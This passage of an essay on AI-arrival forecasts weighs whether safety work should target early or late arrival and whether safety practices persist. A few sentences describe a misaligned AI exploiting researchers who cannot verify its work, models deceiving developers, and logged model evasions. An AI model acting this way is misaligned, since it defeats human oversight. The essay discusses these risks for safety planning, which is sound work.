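- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon was at 1.04 times the predicted pace on the trajectory that the team's model implied, but 0.66 times on the one it had published, which contained an error.
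- The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had it doing.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and the building of data centres. The team itself graded uplift, which is much closer to what the scenario is about, at only 17% of the predicted level. The graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

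By November, uplift no longer looked like the weak point. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, the same team had graded the closely related measure as its worst failure. This reversal suggests that nobody could measure AI-driven acceleration well on either date.

The original scenario did much worse when Naam compared it with work inside the companies. At 80% success, its time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

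A pace below 100% of the scenario's is consistent with what its authors expected. When Scott Alexander introduced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, and the team placed the story at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so they expected events to run slower most of the time. They got the rough order and speed of technical progress right, which is more than most people managed in April 2025. But the team graded its own work, and most of the scenario's alarming claims concern events that have not yet had time to happen.

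### Who answers, and what the question says

The clearest example of how wording changes a forecast is in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, where the answer was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. That 69-year gap is more than five times the 13 years by which the all-tasks date had moved since the previous survey.

This makes it risky to compare surveys that used different definitions. The 2047 forecast from 2023 and the 2050 forecast from this spring's expert panel answered different questions, so their similarity doesn't show that experts' views have stopped changing. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's importance, its panel's answers went up.

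Forecasts can also differ widely when the wording is identical. Epoch surveyed 421 forecasters about a year after Grace's survey, using the same all-tasks definition, and their median was 2030, 17 years earlier than the median in Grace's survey. Progress during that year may explain some of the gap. Most of it probably comes from who answered, because people who follow a newsletter about AI forecasting are likely to already expect a lot from AI.

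Selection is stronger among people who work at AI companies, many of whom presumably joined because they expected AI to matter soon. Employees with shares also have a financial interest in being right. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reported that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so the staff's optimism doesn't come from a higher opinion of today's public models, though it may come from having seen unreleased ones.

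Suppose Anthropic's staff would be this optimistic 95% of the time if AI were about to make such discoveries, and 80% of the time if it weren't. (Both numbers are invented.) An outsider who began with a 20% chance should raise it only to 23% after seeing the survey. If the staff had been pessimistic, the same person should have dropped to about 6%. The AI Futures Project makes this point about insiders' forecasts of automated research. It gives those forecasts a little weight, because if nobody at the companies expected automated research soon, that would be strong evidence against its early arrival.

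Correcting for this bias is also difficult. In 2021 Lifland thought that people in AI safety were more likely than others to have short timelines, and he kept his median at 2060 partly for that reason. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, and he thinks it changed partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner. He may have discounted their views too much in 2021 or given them too much weight in 2024. When forecasters in the same small circle change their minds together, their forecasts shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

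Companies sometimes make predictions that could embarrass them. Anthropic has officially forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives the company some credit for this but argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true. If nothing close to powerful AI exists by mid-2027, outsiders will have good reason to discount Anthropic's next forecast.

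### Good revisions and bad ones

A forecaster who never changes a date isn't more reliable than one who does. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 through the failures of the 2000s and the successes of the 2020s, so it is hard to see what evidence would change his forecast. In contrast, Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would bring his dates forward if benchmark trends kept their pace or revenue grew fourfold in 2026, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The trends held, and he brought his dates forward the following April.

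Lifland's record suggests a different weakness, which is that he updated too slowly. Between 2021 and April 2025 he revised his median for AGI five times, each time to an earlier year, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Someone using all the evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go, but by the third or fourth change Lifland could have. A median also tends to move later as time passes without AGI, which makes five earlier dates in a row stronger evidence of slow updating.

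Probability theory offers a rough check for the opposite mistake. Suppose someone gives a chance p to an event that will eventually either happen or not. If they respond correctly to evidence, the squares of all their later changes should add up, on average, to

p(1 − p).

At 50% this is 0.25. A forecaster could use it all in one jump to certainty, since 0.5² is 0.25, or spread it over many small steps. A forecaster whose estimate keeps swinging back and forth will tend to exceed it.

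In April 2025 Kokotajlo gave AGI an even chance of arriving by some time in 2028. By early 2026 he had cut that to about 27%. His team's November forecast suggests he would now say perhaps 60%, though that figure is a guess. The squares of these two changes, 0.23² and 0.33², add up to 0.16. If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates correctly, the squares of all his changes until the question is settled should total 0.25 on average. Kokotajlo is still about as unsure as when he started, so he should expect another 0.24, for a total of 0.40. This is weak evidence that he overreacted to the slow news of 2025 or is overreacting now, because it covers only one event and he made the changes in smaller steps, which would lower the total.

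The more serious problem is the size of the surprise in November. A sensible forecaster can revise a forecast a lot and still have given the new evidence a reasonable chance in advance. This team's most aggressive model put the chance of the November evidence below 4%. Anyone who tracks dozens of numbers will see a few 4% events, but this miss was on AI's effect on research, which the model was built to predict, so the ranges around the other dates are probably too narrow as well.

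### How far to trust one date

Forecasts of yes-or-no events over short periods have a much better record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed a systematic bias. The questions covered events hours to years away. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting events decades away or a kind of AI that has never existed.

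A forecast that AI will do better on a given benchmark next year therefore deserves a good deal of trust, especially if it follows a steady trend, but a forecast of the year AI will replace AI researchers deserves much less. Between last winter and August, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their dates for the Automated Coder about two years earlier, and the December corrections had moved the model's dates at least three years in the other direction. The team's forecast for 2027 could easily move by two years or more before next Christmas. Anyone about to act on it can ask whether they would regret the decision if that happened.

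The next large test of long-range forecasters will come in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Lifland's team is right, the result will come at least two years too late to help people decide which forecasters to believe.

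## Should safety work be aimed at early or late arrival?

Someone who accepts the case for acting still has to decide what to work on. Monitoring tools for today's models could help within months, while a verified agreement with China could take a decade, and each is most useful in a different future. The value of aiming at a particular arrival date is

probability of that date × leverage.

The leverage of an arrival date is how much good a given effort does if that date turns out to be right. Suppose late arrival has a 60% chance and early arrival 20%, but an extra researcher would do four times as much good if AI came early. Aiming early is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and aiming late 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so early arrival is the better target even though it is less likely. Oscar Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

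### An early attempt to measure leverage

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to quantify the value of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years and of work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He assumed that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving the safety problem, which is sensible when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Under this assumption, one more researcher raises that chance ten times as much in a field of 100 as in a field of 1,000.

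He then multiplied three ratios, using the median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, which was easier to foresee.
- The late problem would receive ten times as much work in total before anyone needed a solution.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. But the guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. With 1.4, the product falls to 0.46, and extra work on late arrival is worth more.

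Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work attracts more work, so anyone who makes the field 1% bigger today also makes it 1% bigger in 2050. A late deadline then no longer dilutes today's contribution, and only the amount of past work on each problem matters. His colleagues guessed that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

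His early period ran until 2035, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo now think AI is more likely to arrive before then than after. If the two periods are equally likely and his other guesses stay the same, both models favour aiming safety work at early arrival, by factors of 15 and 3. But those other guesses are eleven years old, and the field has grown a great deal since.

### Reasons to aim early

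Delaney lists four reasons to aim safety work at early arrival. One is that fewer people will have had the chance to help, which is Cotton-Barratt's point about diminishing returns. Another is that the near future is easier to predict. If AI arrives in 2028, a company we already know will probably build it with methods we already know, so researchers can test safeguards on similar systems now.

His third reason, "firefighting", is that someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will probably expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival. The fourth is that people can switch from short plans to long ones more easily than from long to short. If 2028 passes uneventfully, there will be time to make a new plan, but nobody can go back and do work that was needed by 2028.

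Ryan Greenblatt made a similar case in a reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because people may plan better when they can picture the situation concretely. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would if AI comes early.

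That seems right for security and monitoring, which later systems will also need. It is less convincing for a safeguard built around the quirks of one model, or for a plan that depends on one minister. Switching later also works only for projects that lose little by starting late. Delaney accepts that nobody can build a research community in a rush at the end. If everyone spends the next four years on urgent projects, the field will be short of experienced people in 2035.

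### Reasons to aim late

On the other side, Delaney gives five reasons to aim at late arrival. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some work has to be done in sequence. Politics may improve, which matters if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules. People who expect disaster if AI arrives early may do more good by preparing for futures where they have a chance of success, which he calls "playing to your outs". And the best futures may be easier to reach if society has longer to prepare, although China or another autocracy might be leading by then.

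Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives two reasons to start some work early. Some tasks have to be done in order, just as builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, however many of them there are. An hour spent recruiting people early on could also produce a hundred hours of work later. But specific research done decades too soon could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or someone might have done it anyway.

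Ord was least certain that the work had to be done in sequence. The business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, so the skyscraper argument supports slow diplomacy better than it supports starting all research decades early. In 2014 he advised spending about ten years mostly on recruiting, learning and choosing a direction, and then doing more direct research. That period ended in 2024, so anyone still following his schedule would now be moving towards direct work.

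"Firefighting" and "playing to your outs" seem to conflict, but both follow from the fact that effort matters most when the outcome is in doubt. Let s be the chance that things go well, and suppose each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. A small effort then raises the chance of success in proportion to

s(1 − s).

An optimist might put s at 70% if AI arrives early and 98% if it arrives late. The formula then gives 0.21 for early arrival and 0.02 for late, so effort matters about 11 times as much in the early case. A pessimist who puts s at 2% for early arrival and 30% for late gets 0.02 and 0.21, so effort matters about 11 times as much in the late case. The two could agree on how likely each arrival date is and still disagree about whether to prepare for early or late arrival.

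Delaney thinks the reasons for aiming early are a bit stronger, and suggests focusing on the date at roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast. That date was about the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, and is around 2033 on Ord's. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic, and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their work under every possible arrival date.

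### MacAskill and Taylor's comparison

In January 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor compared early and late arrival in more detail in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. They considered three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, the leader is probably one of today's top American companies. AI then improves very quickly through better software, while governments have hardly adopted it. By 2035, people have had years to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower, but China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and people may be able to use human-level AI workers for some time before superintelligence arrives.

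MacAskill and Taylor separate preventing an AI takeover from improving what happens if there isn't one. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if we do. The expected value of the future is P × K, if a future after takeover counts as zero. Raising P by a small amount ΔP adds

ΔP × K,

and raising K by ΔK adds

P × ΔK.

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if the world is heading for dictatorship than if it is heading for something better. Likewise, making dictatorship less likely achieves little if AI takes over anyway.

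To compare K across the three dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of clearing each of four hurdles and multiplied the results. Each cell lists Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
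| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Society thinks those values through and bargains successfully | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future (K) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's, which they round to a range of 30–50%. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

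That comparison leaves out how likely each date is. For someone who thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035, work aimed at 2027 has to cut the risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as work aimed at 2035.

### What they advise researchers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would clear the 30–50% hurdle, so those people should focus on early arrival. Funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be scarce, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time left. With more time, funders can support new organisations and perhaps eventually pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

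People who want to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided should probably aim later still, around 2045. MacAskill and Taylor think the chance of avoiding takeover (P) is higher on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on safety and progress will probably be slower when it matters most. They are unsure whether the value of the future without a takeover (K) is easier or harder to improve on those timelines. Greenblatt considers this the best argument against focusing on early arrival, but doubts that much of the work should go into improving K, or that such work has more leverage on longer timelines.

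The advice to researchers was also easier to follow in January, when the end of 2027 was 23 months away, than it is now, with less than 13 months left. People who trust the November forecasts now consider the 2027 scenario more likely, but a new project aimed at it can accomplish less than it could have in January. An engineer who already works on monitoring at an AI company can still do a lot in a year, but not someone who needs that year to learn the field.

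### Testing the assumptions

One of the main reasons given for aiming later is that resources are growing. The effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much of AI safety, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year. If that continues for the eight years between the first two scenarios, the movement will be two to six times as large.

But a larger field also leaves less for each person to add. If a donor's investments and total spending on safety both grow fourfold, the donor still has the same share of the total, and on Cotton-Barratt's assumption of diminishing returns, the money does as much good as before. Growth makes late arrival a better target only for someone whose money or skills will grow faster than the field.

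The assumption about China matters more. In the three scenarios, Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate every other country. Taylor and MacAskill both think that if China did so, there would be about an even chance of a tiny group ending up in control. For the United States, Taylor puts that chance between 7% and 22%, depending on the date, and MacAskill puts it between 10% and 20%.

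To see how much depends on this, we can hold China's chance at 10% throughout and give the United States 75% in both later scenarios. Taylor's value for 2035 then rises from 0.27 to 0.30. Her value for 2045 rises to only 0.19, but her worries about China also lower her estimates for values and for society's reflection on them. If those two estimates were as high in 2045 as in 2035, the value for 2045 would also be 0.30. Very late arrival would then carry no penalty, and work aimed at 2027 would have to cut the risk by over 40% more than work aimed at either later date.

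MacAskill and Taylor give reasons to expect China to gain ground. It may learn to make advanced chips, and if AI arrives late, how fast a country can build chip factories may matter more than clever software. That is plausible, but it is much harder to guess how either country will be governed in 2045.

Taylor's arithmetic also contains a small mistake. Her four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so on her figures the future is worth about 75% more in 2035 than in 2045, rather than 93% more. The correction doesn't change the ranking.

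MacAskill's estimates of K differ from his coauthor's by a factor of four or five, mainly because he thinks good enough values are much rarer. Their advice is similar only because it depends on the ratios between their estimates for different dates. They also warn that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They first expected the longest timelines to look best, and changed their minds largely because of China. The 30–50% figure is therefore a poor basis for choosing a career, but the argument for considering K as well as P doesn't depend on it.

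### How much a long project loses

A simpler calculation is more useful for someone considering a slow project. In his March essay, Ord uses the example of a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and get read widely enough to matter. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. If the book would be worthless once AI arrives, its expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be.

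If a project helps only when it is ready in time, its expected value is its full value multiplied by its chance of being ready. To beat an alternative that helps immediately, its full value must be more than 1/p times the alternative's, where p is that chance.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Value the project keeps | How many times as good it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.7 |
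| 60% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 63% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before January 2033, almost seven years later. He now expects it sooner, so he may put the chance of arrival within five years above 60%. At 60%, Ord's book loses more than half its value, but writing it is still the right choice if, before that loss, it would do three times as much good as the author's next best option.

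Ord thinks gaps of that size are common. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, he said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this would hardly matter if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives.

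Ord has a personal reason to believe this. When he started *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he wasn't sure he should write it, because he thought AGI might be too close. Many people working on those threats now tell him the book inspired them. But this is one success, and we don't hear about the books that didn't matter. Few people can expect their slow project to be 100 times better than their fast one.

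The table also leaves out the extra value of working on safety while few others do. Ord accepts that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If it doubles the value of direct work done now, a five-year project has to be five times as good when there is a 60% chance that AI arrives before the project ends, and 2.5 times as good when the chance is 20%. A student who expects a doctorate to make their safety research much better could reasonably finish the degree on Ord's forecast, but on Kokotajlo's the improvement would have to be very large.

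### Late arrival in a different world

A slow project may also finish in a world that its founders didn't plan for. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the same American president and mostly the same companies and technologies. By 2035, a crash might have ruined today's leading companies, China might have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment might have reached double digits. American export controls on chips might have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote.

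The leading companies can change even faster. In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo asked which of the two he should work on. One reply favoured short timelines because people in AI safety knew which projects would probably build the technology, and some already worked on those projects. Anthropic, whose research is now central to the forecasts for 2027, was founded the following year.

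Some plans make sense only if AI comes late. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to the American companies would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important project if AI were ten years away. He also thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, and that an agreement between the United States and China will seem more realistic once leaders can see the danger in existing systems.

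Ord uses a Cold War example to show what time can do. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets but had to prove that they had done so. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord complains that many people who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day thinking about it.

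Late arrival could also make politics worse. Ord worries that if years pass without transformative AI, people will stop listening to those who warned about it. MacAskill and Taylor expect governments to take more control of AI, and think people in AI safety will have less influence over a government project than over today's companies. Politics might still improve, which is a good reason to prepare some proposals that are impossible now, but not to postpone those that are already possible.

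Given this uncertainty, Ord advises relying less on the details of the present. He suggests that people spend less time on daily AI news and be less willing to give up their principles to please whoever currently runs a company or a government. This advice has a drawback if AI arrives in 2028, because the people in charge now will then make the decisions that matter.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

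The calculation for Ord's book assumed that a project is worthless if AI arrives before it is finished. Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), argues that this assumption is wrong for research. If AIs that can do research arrive first, they can take over a half-finished line of work, and people who already understand that work will be able to direct them better. His main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how systems with goals reason and make decisions, which may be decades from any practical use.

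Let h be the share of a project's value that survives if AI arrives before it is finished. The project then keeps

(1 − F) + F × h

of its value, where F is the chance that AI arrives first. One reader of Nesov's post guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. If we take h to be 10% and F to be 60%, the project keeps 46% of its value instead of 40%, which is hardly any different. If h is 50%, it keeps 70%. The handover matters most to people who are almost sure that AI will come early. At 95%, even an h of 10% raises what the project keeps from 5% to 14.5%, nearly three times as much.

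The size of h depends partly on whether anyone will tell AI to continue the work. Another reader argued that company leaders would decide how to use their AI researchers, so people working on an unpopular theory should first try to make it credible. A third replied that outsiders could use public models, as they do now. That might not be enough if the companies kept their best models, or most of their chips, for their own research.

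The companies have said they will turn AI labour towards safety when the critical period comes. But when Wiblin interviewed Ajeya Cotra about that plan in October 2025, no company had committed a specific share of its AI labour. Competition would give each company a strong reason to devote less of it to safety than it had suggested.

The AI also has to be trustworthy. A researcher who can't yet solve a problem may be unable to tell whether an AI has solved it, and a misaligned AI could exploit that. Half-finished research might do harm if it sends thousands of AI researchers in the wrong direction. And people who enjoy abstract theory have a reason to welcome an argument that it will be useful.

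METR's tests of judgement provide some support for Nesov. If AI is poor at deciding what is worth studying, as its failed attempts to design new evaluations suggest, people who have already found good questions can supply what it lacks. But the same weakness would make AI worse at finishing conceptual research. His argument is strongest for work that defines a problem clearly or finds a way to check the answer, since both would help people supervise the AI that did the rest. It also suggests putting off projects that mainly need engineering, because AI may soon do that part cheaply.

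### Three projects and three dates

A reader of Delaney's post suggested comparing projects in a table, with a row for each project and a column for each arrival date. In the invented example below, each number is how much good one team would do on that project if AI arrived on that date.

| Project | AI arrives in 2028 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools for current models | 10 | 4 | 1 |
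| Training safety researchers | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Preparing a verifiable US–China treaty | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The monitoring tools are less valuable the later AI arrives, because other people would have built something similar by then. The training programme will have produced hardly anyone by 2028. The treaty does nothing unless both governments have time to negotiate it.

We get a project's expected value by multiplying each number by the chance of that date and adding up the results. With chances of 60%, 25% and 15%, for example, the monitoring tools are worth 6 + 1 + 0.15, or about 7.2.

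| Chance of 2028, 2035 and 2045 | Monitoring | Training | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 25%, 15% | **7.2** | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 5.7 | **6.6** | 5.4 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 4.8 | **8.3** | 6.0 |
| 5%, 25%, 70% | 2.2 | 8.7 | **12.2** |

Each project ranks first on at least one forecast. In the second row, the training programme ranks first even though 2028 is the most likely arrival date and the programme achieves almost nothing if AI arrives then. If the remaining probability is split 60:40 between 2035 and 2045, monitoring ranks above training only when the chance of arrival in 2028 exceeds about 46%.

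Ord considers it a mistake to choose a plan mainly to avoid regret. A cautious person might choose the training programme whatever the forecast, because it never ranks last. But with a 70% chance of arrival in 2045, that choice would give up nearly 30% of the treaty project's value.

These figures are for the first team on each project. Suppose there are three teams to assign, and a second team on the same project does half as much good as the first. In the second row, the best split is one team per project, for a total of 17.7. Putting all three on training would achieve only 12.1, even if the third team did a third as much good as the first. With a 60% chance of arrival in 2028, the best split is two teams on monitoring and one on training. With a 70% chance of arrival in 2045, it is two on the treaty and one on training.

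This reasoning is behind Ord's advice that people should specialise, while governments and the field as a whole make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. Delaney recommends that staff at AI companies and in key government posts concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later arrival, even if they all accept the same forecast. For example, an engineer with access to a company's models might score 20 on monitoring in 2028, while a student would score zero.

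To choose well between early and late arrival, people also need to know how many others are already preparing for each, and apparently nobody has counted. Ord suspects that people in AI safety are close to betting on early arrival, though he thinks governments still do too little to prepare for it. A commenter on the Forum version of his essay disagrees, saying that much of the field's research on problems other than alignment never considers how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Large funders could partly settle this by sorting their existing grants by the year each was expected to start producing benefits.

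## Do habits formed now last?

Predicting when advanced AI will arrive would matter less if some safety work were worth doing whatever the date. People often say this about working habits, such as reporting accidents and letting outsiders check a company's claims. On this view, a company that forms these habits with today's systems will still have them when its systems become dangerous.

The argument has three premises:

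- Practices that people set up while the stakes are low persist.
- Those practices still fit when the stakes are high.
- People can't adopt them quickly at that point.

The argument fails if any of these three premises is false. If practices don't persist, a company that logs incidents in 2026 may have stopped by the time a log could prevent a disaster. If they persist but no longer fit, staff will check for the wrong thing. And if a company could adopt them within weeks of needing them, it could safely wait. If each premise independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 34%.

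The later AI arrives, the longer a practice has to last. In the table, a practice has the same chance of surviving each year, starting from now.

| Chance of surviving each year | In use at the end of 2028 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 13% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 63% | 38% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% | 83% |

Even a fragile practice will probably survive until 2028. A practice meant for 2045 needs something to hold it in place.

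### Why some practices stick

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives difficult or unlikely. David (1985) gave the most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870, partly to stop its metal arms from jamming. Other typewriter designs soon avoided the jams, and Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

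In David's account, touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and teachers taught it on QWERTY keyboards. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices owned, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next, an effect economists call increasing returns. Switching costs also helped keep the layout in place, because a manufacturer could change its keys cheaply but a typist could not easily learn a new layout.

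David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and after each draw you put the ball back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds 50 of each, drawing a red ball raises the chance by only half a percentage point, so the early draws matter most, even though they are random.

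Arthur (1989) argues in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that luck in early adoption can decide which technology an economy ends up with. Puffert gives a simple version of the model in *Path dependence*. Some people value technique A two points more than technique B, others prefer B by the same amount, and every ten earlier users add one point to a technique's value. Once A has over 20 more users than B, even the people who prefer B are better off choosing A.

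Trained staff could keep a safety practice in place in much the same way. An evaluator who has learned to investigate one company's models can do the next investigation faster, and engineers who have built a reporting system would have to do extra work to replace it. Law keeps a practice in place more firmly, because courts usually follow earlier decisions and a statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, even if the companies would rather stop complying.

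Law can preserve bad practices too. British railways hauled coal in tiny wagons until after the Second World War, although Puffert cites an estimate that modern wagons and equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The mines owned many of the wagons, and nineteenth-century rules protecting the mines made replacement too expensive for the railways. The tiny wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised coal and the railways.

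The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people have exaggerated the harm from path dependence, because anyone who foresees a better outcome can profit by steering others towards it. They found that the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most 2–6% more efficient than QWERTY. This is a good objection to calling QWERTY a harmful mistake, but the argument from habits depends only on the weaker claim that early choices last.

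A bigger problem with the keyboard comparison is that an AI company may gain by dropping a safety practice that its rivals keep, whereas typists gained by using the same keyboard as everyone else. Increasing returns won't preserve the practice unless somebody with influence over the company, such as its staff, customers or regulator, would object if the company dropped it.

### Lapses can become normal

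The same forces can preserve carelessness. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened at NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, decided the seals had enough margin, and kept flying. More damage followed, and after each safe return the engineers accepted a little more of it.

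On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them. A booster joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

The government's investigators later compared the temperatures of all the earlier flights. The seals had been damaged on three of the 20 warmer flights and on all four of the coldest. NASA and its contractor already had these figures, but in the debate that night they had looked mainly at the flights with damage, which hid the link between cold and damage.

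Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance". She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. They kept up the habit of holding reviews and filling in paperwork, but steadily loosened their standard for what counted as a problem. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance issue.

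Early practice is valuable only if people practise the right response. A company that logs its models' evasions for five years but releases the models anyway may teach its staff that evasions are normal.

### Fifty years of aviation reports

American aviation is a better precedent. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own crews, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

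The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in April 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names and other identifying details. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

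NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has recently received around 8,000 a month, for a total of more than two million. That is about a twentyfold increase, while the number of passengers on American airlines has grown only about fourfold. Some of the extra reports come from airlines that forward those from their own schemes, so pilots' willingness to report has grown less than these figures suggest. Nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period. But the practice has lasted, and it still works even though cockpits have changed enormously since 1976.

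This history supports the first two premises better than the third. The FAA and NASA built the system after the crash, when the stakes were already high, and had it running within 17 months. An AI company might also be able to copy a good reporting scheme in little more than a year. That would be fast enough if AI arrives in 2040, but not if the November forecasts are right.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report incidents, because reporting can protect their licences. An AI company that publishes an embarrassing incident gets no comparable protection.

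### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have only recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. OpenAI followed a month later by reaching agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

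| Evaluators | Access | What the company can keep out of reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Certain sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and some of what staff tell them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

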